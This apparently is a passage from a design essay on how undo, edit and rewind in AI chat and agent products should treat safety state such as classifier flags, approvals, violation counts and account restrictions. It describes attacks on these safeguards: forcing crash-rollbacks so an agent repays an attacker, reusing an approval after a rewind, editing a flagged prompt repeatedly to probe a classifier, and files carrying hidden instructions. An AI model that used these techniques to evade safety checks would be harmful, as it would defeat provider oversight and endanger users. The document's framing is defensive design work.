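Crash recovery aims to return a system to its latest state, while a user who presses undo wants to go back to an earlier one. Saving more information before a payment helps an agent find out after a crash that it has paid, but it doesn't help a user who has changed their mind. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, note that log-based recovery systems don't allow a rollback past the point where something reached the outside world.

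A system can also delay the output. Some email programs hold a sent message for a few seconds so that the user can cancel it. A chatbot that streams its reply shows words immediately, so it can't take them back if a classifier flags them a moment later.

### Rewind, repair and replay for email

Brown and Patterson wanted undo to work even after users had seen the results. They built it for email server administrators, whom they call operators. An operator might misconfigure a spam filter and discover days later that it had been deleting real mail. Restoring a backup would bring back the old filter, but it would also lose everything that had happened since the backup.

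Their tool handles this in three steps:

- Rewind: the operator returns everything on the server's disks, including the operating system, to a time before the mistake.
- Repair: the operator fixes the problem in any way they like, even by replacing the email software.
- Replay: the tool repeats what users and senders did after that time, now on the repaired server.

Replay works because the tool records users' requests separately from what the server did with them. A program between the users and the server logs each request before the server processes it. If Omar deletes a message, the log records the delete request and a permanent identifier for the message. The server's own numbering wouldn't work because it can change during the repair. Even if the faulty server lost an incoming email, the tool still has a copy to deliver during the replay.

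The repair is meant to change the results of the replay, so Brown and Patterson deal only with differences that affect something a user has already seen. If a message that Omar read disappears during the replay because the new filter classes it as spam, the tool puts a note in his mailbox explaining the change and apologising for it. If messages he has never seen appear, the tool adds no note, because he would expect new mail. If the replay needs a folder that no longer exists, the tool creates a substitute in a Lost & Found folder.

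Later actions may have depended on the old results. Omar might have deleted a message because of its contents, which the repair might change. The tool can't determine whether he would still want to delete it, so it cancels the deletion and notifies him. This leaves him some work but avoids losing a message he might need.

The tool also doesn't retry a failed request if the user knew it had failed. Suppose Omar tried to create a folder with a forbidden name, got an error and chose another name. The repaired server might accept the first name, but creating that folder now would only confuse him.

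The tool has more flexibility with incoming mail because it can delay the final failure notice. When the server can't deliver a message, the tool immediately tells the sender that it will keep trying, then holds back the final notice, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the server within that time, the message arrives normally. Once the final notice has gone out, the tool won't deliver the message in a replay, because the sender may already have reacted, perhaps by phoning instead.

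Tests with 10,000 simulated users showed that the method was practical but slow. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The tool could then replay about 8.8 requests a second, while normal use produced at most 6.7, so half an hour of busy traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. A 120 GB disk, large for the time, could hold about three weeks of requests.

Brown and Patterson believed that users would accept surprising changes if the undo tool explained them well, but didn't test this in their 2003 paper. As evidence, they noted that people already put up with virus filters that replace a message with an explanation. In a 2004 study with human participants, Brown, Chung and colleagues found that the tool improved dependability, though some of its behaviour needed work.

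A provider that discovers a fault in its safety classifier is in a similar position to the operator with the bad spam filter. If it has kept the flagged messages, it can run the repaired classifier on them and correct the counts that depended on the false positives. Answering the refused messages now would make little sense, because the users have long since reworded them or given up. If the provider has kept only the old scores, as Anthropic may do for several years after deleting the text, it can't run the repaired classifier on those messages.

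### Where the comparison breaks down

Database recovery relies on getting the same result when it repeats a logged change, but a language model may write something different each time it gets the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues point out that this happens even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change the model's words.

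Brown and Patterson's tool tolerates some differences, but its way of finding them wouldn't work for a chatbot. For most requests, it saves a hash of the output and compares it with the hash from the replay. An unchanged email produces the same hash, but if a model's answer differs by even one word on replay, the hash changes. The tool would therefore report an inconsistency on almost every turn, even when the meaning was the same.

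Replaying the user's side of a chat is also difficult. Suppose Omar edits his third message to ask for holiday ideas in Portugal instead of Spain. His fourth message was "Tell me more about the second one", which referred to Granada. In a replay, it would refer to whatever came second in the new list. Chat products usually avoid this by dropping the later messages from the new branch, so an edit does less than Brown and Patterson's undo.

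Safety flags differ from most of what a database logs because they are uncertain judgements. Oracle's log may omit that a raise was cancelled, but there is no doubt that someone entered 3,045. A flag combines the score a classifier gave a message, which is a fact, with a guess about what the message meant. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. About half of its flags would be wrong. A perfect audit log would preserve those mistakes, and recovering the log after a crash would restore them.

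The older systems also give more trust to the person who starts the rollback. Nadia can delete entries from her own reflog, and this does little harm because the reflog exists to help her. Brown and Patterson's operator can change anything. Brown and Patterson did consider outside attackers, who could fill the log with invalid email, and had the tool reject some of it on arrival, but that check would not stop an operator from abusing undo.

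In an AI product, the person who presses undo may be the one the safety system is meant to stop. In Zheng and colleagues' example of the reused deletion approval, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent. The company's records show one approval and two deletions, and an auditor would find the mismatch only by comparing the approvals with the actions.

An attacker may not need access to the undo button. In another of their examples, an agent pays Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm the receipt. Bob's service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software automatically restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays him again. Bob can repeat this, and each payment looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number. The attacker causes these crashes deliberately, whereas database designers usually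 assume that crashes are accidental.

Finally, most users of AI products have no log to inspect. Nadia can open the reflog to see where her branch has been, and a database administrator can query an audit table. Developers who use Anthropic's API can check which models handled a request, but someone in a chat app usually can't look up a conversation's flags or an account's violation count. Brown and Patterson's email users couldn't read the operator's log either, but the tool sent them a message when a rollback changed something they had seen. In chat products, the user starts the undo and the provider has the log, so the user may need an explanation of what hasn't changed.

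## What should undo reset, and what should it keep?

Undo should reset safety state that depends on text or files the user has changed, and keep safety state that records a past event, a limit the user set, or a decision about an account. Clearing everything or clearing nothing would be easier to build, and there are good arguments for each.

### The case for clearing everything

One possible position is that undoing an action should also remove any flag or model switch it caused. Nobody seems to defend this position in full, so the argument is partly a reconstruction. It extends the closest published advice, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), that "every consequential agent action should be undoable where technically feasible".

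People who use agents often need to undo something. In a 2026 business survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. Clearing everything on undo would end the harm from a false positive as soon as the user edited the message. DeVilling points to people who review a competitor's pictures and then want to create their own in the same chat. Opening a new chat would clear a flag on the conversation anyway, so keeping the flag after an undo mainly hurts people who don't know that a new chat clears it.

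The same argument doesn't work for account records, which remain when a user starts a new chat. If every edit lowered the violation count, an attacker could keep trying without limit. DeVilling also acknowledges that a product with no memory between chats may miss systematic violations.

### The case for clearing nothing

OpenAI's rules for developers come closest to this position. When OpenAI is highly confident that one of a developer's users has broken its policies, it blocks that user's identifier from its models and "cannot currently unblock" it. It also tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. These rules don't cover edits, and OpenAI lets some other restrictions expire, so this position is also a reconstruction.

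In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) propose a running risk score for the whole conversation, because checks on single exchanges miss harm that builds up gradually. Their reasoning supports keeping the score after an undo, since an edit that reset it would hide the pattern, just as clearing an account's history would. A provider also can't tell whether someone edited a message because they changed their mind or to get past the filter.

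But a product that clears nothing keeps permissions as well as restrictions, which can make it less safe. In the office network example, Mara's assistant ran a second scan because her approval had outlasted the task she gave it for. Clearing nothing also leaves harmless users stuck with conversation flags that an attacker can escape by opening a new chat.

### Deciding by what the state is about

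Some research on agents already treats different kinds of state differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which a system can always roll back by shortening the transcript, from its effects on the outside world, which the system can reverse only in part. *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between rolling back a stored fact, a partly finished task and an external effect. Of the 435 works it surveyed, only 27 offered any rollback.

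*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a complete record of that state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Waghmare and Sufi wrote these requirements for actions such as editing a file, but the requirements are also useful for safety state. A flag on a conversation can meet all three, but a ban fails the second because only the provider can lift it, and a spent approval fails the third because a service has already acted on it.

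The table extends this approach to the main kinds of safety state. It is a proposal, not an industry standard.

| Safety state | What undo should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about text | Recompute it when the text changes | It described words that are no longer in the transcript |
| Model switch | End it once its cause is gone and the new text passes | The conversation no longer gives a reason for the weaker model |
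| Approval or test result | Cancel it if the thing approved or tested has changed | Nobody has approved or tested the new version |
| Limit the user set | Keep it until the user lifts it | An unneeded limit costs one question, but losing a needed one can cause damage |
| Spent approval | Keep it spent | The action it allowed has already happened |
| Count of flagged attempts | Keep it until it expires | Lowering it would give an attacker more tries |
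| Incident record | Keep it, and add that the user withdrew the message | A reviewer needs both facts |
| Account restriction | Keep it, show it and allow an appeal | An edit doesn't change past conduct, but the restriction may be a mistake |

A single flag can fall under several of these rules. When a user edits a flagged message, the judgement about the old text no longer applies, but the record of the attempt still counts until it expires.

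In the earlier notation, the user expects f(T′, S₀), but a product that clears nothing delivers f(T′, S). The rules in the table would deliver f(T′, S′), where S′ keeps the parts of S that record events, limits and restrictions, and drops or rechecks the parts that depended on the old text or files. S′ differs from S₀ because fully restoring S₀ could make a used approval valid again.

### Details that the rules have to settle

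When a user edits a conversation after a model switch, the product should run the original model's classifiers on the edited transcript and switch back only if they flag nothing, because an edit can remove one problem and leave another. If the user chose the weaker model, the product should keep using it.

The same reasoning applies to sharing. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may prevent users from sharing a chat that contains a flagged prompt. If the user edits out the prompt, sharing should become available again, as long as the link doesn't expose the old version.

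If a product saves a file's hash with the user's approval, it can later check whether the file has changed. A "don't ask again" permission is harder to handle because it covers a type of command instead of one version of a file. The user gave it for a particular task, and a rewind may remove that task. The product could list the permissions granted since the restore point and ask the user once which to keep.

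Limits need a similar distinction. If Priya edits "Don't push until I've reviewed it" to "Push when you've finished", she has clearly lifted the limit, but if she rewinds past that message to redesign the form, she probably hasn't thought about the limit. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface called TaskVM that stores such limits separately from the agent's plan. A user can pin a flight booking so that the agent must leave it alone, then change the rest of the task.

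Sometimes the cause of a safety judgement survives outside the transcript. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that records whether an agent has read data and then asks for approval before the agent sends anything to a destination that isn't on an approved list. In recorded test runs, it would have asked for approval before all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The recordings can't show whether a user would have refused. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked only nine more times than the simpler rule. It caught all 11 extra attack actions because it treated web requests as a way for data to leak. If a user rewinds to before the agent read the data, the guard should clear its record of the read only if the agent has no other copy of the data, such as a downloaded file.

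The main objection to sorting state into categories is that people will disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and only 75 of the resulting 148 ratings matched the originals. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

A provider therefore needs a default for unclear cases. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts any tool it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class. For safety state, a cautious default would be to drop unclear permissions and keep unclear restrictions briefly, with a notice.

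### An edited disclosure of self-harm

Suppose a user writes that they don't want to live, then edits the message to ask about medicine doses instead. If the product checks only the new text, the question will seem harmless, but the first message may have revealed a danger that the edit doesn't remove.

The product should keep a note of the danger for a limited time and use it only to answer more carefully. It shouldn't count the message as a violation. OpenAI's safety summaries have a similar purpose. OpenAI consulted mental health experts on when to create them and how long ChatGPT should consider the earlier context. OpenAI also tells users that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself mean it will permanently close their account.

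Such a note can be wrong. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT's moderation system treats real therapy transcripts, includes a flagged exchange between a therapist and a client. A trainee therapist who pasted in that exchange would reveal nothing about their own safety.

The chatbot could say in its reply that an earlier message sounded worrying and ask whether the user is safe. The user could then explain that the words came from a transcript or a novel. The chatbot could accept the explanation and change its tone, but it should still leave out dangerous details, because someone at risk might give the same explanation.

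A notice at the moment of the edit, such as "We've kept a note of what you wrote", might discourage people from asking for help. A settings page could explain the notes and how long they last without confronting anyone in a crisis. Nobody seems to have tested how people in distress react to either approach.

### A flag caused by someone else's file

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's security report, and a classifier flags a passage in it. Rewording the request leaves the report in the conversation, so the product should identify the file, offer to remove it, and then check the remaining text.

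Deciding whether the flag should count against the user is harder. If flagged files never counted, an attacker could put a harmful request in one and claim that somebody else wrote it. But a classifier may flag the same innocent file on every turn. The product could use the file's hash to count it only once, however often the classifier flags it. An altered copy would have a different hash, so each new version an attacker tried could count again.

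The file may also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In that case the user is the target of the attack, and the incident record should identify the file as the source.

### A shared organisation account

If one employee's requests trigger a restriction that locks a whole company out of a model, a colleague can't lift the restriction by editing their own messages, and the employee shouldn't be able to lift it by editing the messages that caused it. A narrower restriction would solve most of the problem.

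The per-user safety identifiers described earlier already let OpenAI do this for cybersecurity restrictions, after warnings and a human review. Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to several AI providers, can also send such identifiers to Anthropic and Meta, according to the company's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

The identifier doesn't have to reveal who the person is, because developers can send a hash of a username or email address. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID instead. A session ID is a weaker identifier, since a visitor who starts a new session would probably get a new ID.

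Restricting only one person protects their colleagues but can be harsher on that person. OpenAI's cybersecurity restrictions normally end after seven days, but the blocks it places on individual identifiers under its general safety checks have no such end date. If OpenAI can't unblock an identifier, the person may not regain access under that identifier even after a successful appeal. Any restriction that relies on an uncertain judgement should be reversible.

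The notices should also differ by recipient. Everyone affected needs to know that the restriction covers the organisation and when it ends, but only the employee and an administrator need to know which requests caused it.

### Many small edits

An attacker can change one word of a flagged message, get another refusal, and repeat this 30 times, while the transcript contains only the latest version. The classifier should evaluate each version on its own, but each refusal should add to the count of flagged attempts.

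A more careful attacker edits a harmless-looking question 30 times and gets an answer each time. None of the edits raises a flag, though the answers may add up to something harmful. The score that Mishra and colleagues propose could detect this only if it also covered the replaced versions. Part of the score measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening request. If editing the first message changed that starting point, the attacker could reset that part of the score.

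Mishra and colleagues trained their detector on synthetic conversations and tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 harmless chats. It achieved an AUC of 0.919 out of 1. Each test conversation had only three user messages, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle an attack with 30 edits.

Harmless users also edit repeatedly, especially when a false positive blocks them, so the product should count flagged versions instead of edits and begin with a mild response. Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning or added friction, and OpenAI sometimes delays a streamed reply while it runs more checks. A short delay would inconvenience a harmless user much less than a suspension would.

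### What to say at the moment of undo

A notice should explain what undo leaves in place and what the user can do about it. After an edit, the notice can appear next to the new reply. If a rewind affects files, permissions or outside services, the notice should appear while the user can still cancel.

| Situation | Example wording |
|---|---|
| A model switch ends | "Your edited message passed our checks, so you're back on your usual model." |
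| A file still causes a flag | "Supplier-report.pdf triggered a safety check. Remove it to return to your usual model." |
| A permission remains | "You allowed network scans after this point. Keep allowing them, or ask each time?" |
| A limit remains | "'Don't push until I've reviewed it' still applies. Keep it or lift it?" |
| An external effect remains | "Going back won't cancel the email the agent sent to Bob. Do you want to send a correction?" |
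| An account warning remains | "Editing this message doesn't remove your account warning, which expires on 14 January. You can ask for a review." |

The offer to send a correction follows a recommendation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that the interface should make clear when undo is impossible and offer the best alternative.

Some evidence suggests that people value this kind of information. TaskVM previews what a rollback will restore and marks the effects it can't reverse. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent with prerecorded actions, using both TaskVM and an ordinary chat interface. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven used rollback with TaskVM, and two used it with chat.

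The interfaces differed in many ways, so the preview may not explain these results. Trust also rose from 4.36 to 5.54, although participants' own interventions succeeded equally often with both interfaces, in 18 of 35 scored cases. A notice that makes people feel safer without helping them act correctly could lead them to take more risks.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension with 45 frequent chatbot users over two weeks of everyday use. The extension flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence in chatbot replies. Nearly all the users reported greater awareness of AI's risks, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour noticeably. A notice at undo may work better if it includes a button that fixes the problem, because the user can then act immediately.

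The researchers kept the notices small and put the details behind a click, partly because people learn to ignore repeated warnings. An undo notice should likewise appear only when undo has changed or kept something important. Its wording may matter too. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that the style of a refusal strongly affected people's reactions, though it didn't test undo notices.

### How much to disclose

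A notice can tell users what a restriction covers, the general reason for it, when it ends and how to challenge it, without revealing the classifier's score, its threshold or the exact words it flagged. The argument for hidden safeguards was that a notice helps attackers learn which requests get through, but attackers already learn something from every refusal.

Anthropic already gives developers a general reason for most refusals. The most useful addition for someone who is stuck would be the name of the file or message that caused the refusal.

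That information is more useful to an attacker the more precise it is. If one of eight files triggers the classifier, the attacker can find it in three tests by testing half of the remaining files each time, so naming the file saves at most three tests. If one line in a 17,000-line file is responsible, finding it takes up to 15 tests, some of which would add to the count of flagged attempts. Naming the line would save the attacker much more, so a product could reasonably name the file but not the line. These figures assume that one file or line triggers the flag by itself and that the classifier gives consistent answers.

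Making safety flags expire limits the harm from a mistaken flag without letting users erase flags by editing. The expiry period should start when the flagged event happens, and later harmless edits should neither restart nor shorten it. Its length should depend on what the flag is for. If a flag switches a conversation to another model, the switch can end as soon as the edited text passes the safety check, but a count of attempts has to last long enough that waiting for it to expire would slow an attacker down. A provider may need to keep an incident record for longer, but it can stop using the record in decisions about the account after a set date.

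Appeals can correct mistakes before the expiry date. They are a poor way to probe the system because a review takes time and draws attention to the account. OpenAI lets users request a review of a warning as well as a suspension or closure, so they can challenge a mistake before it leads to a harsher penalty. They can do this only if they know about the warning. Providers should therefore notify users before a hidden count triggers a restriction, and remove a mistaken flag from the count after a successful appeal.
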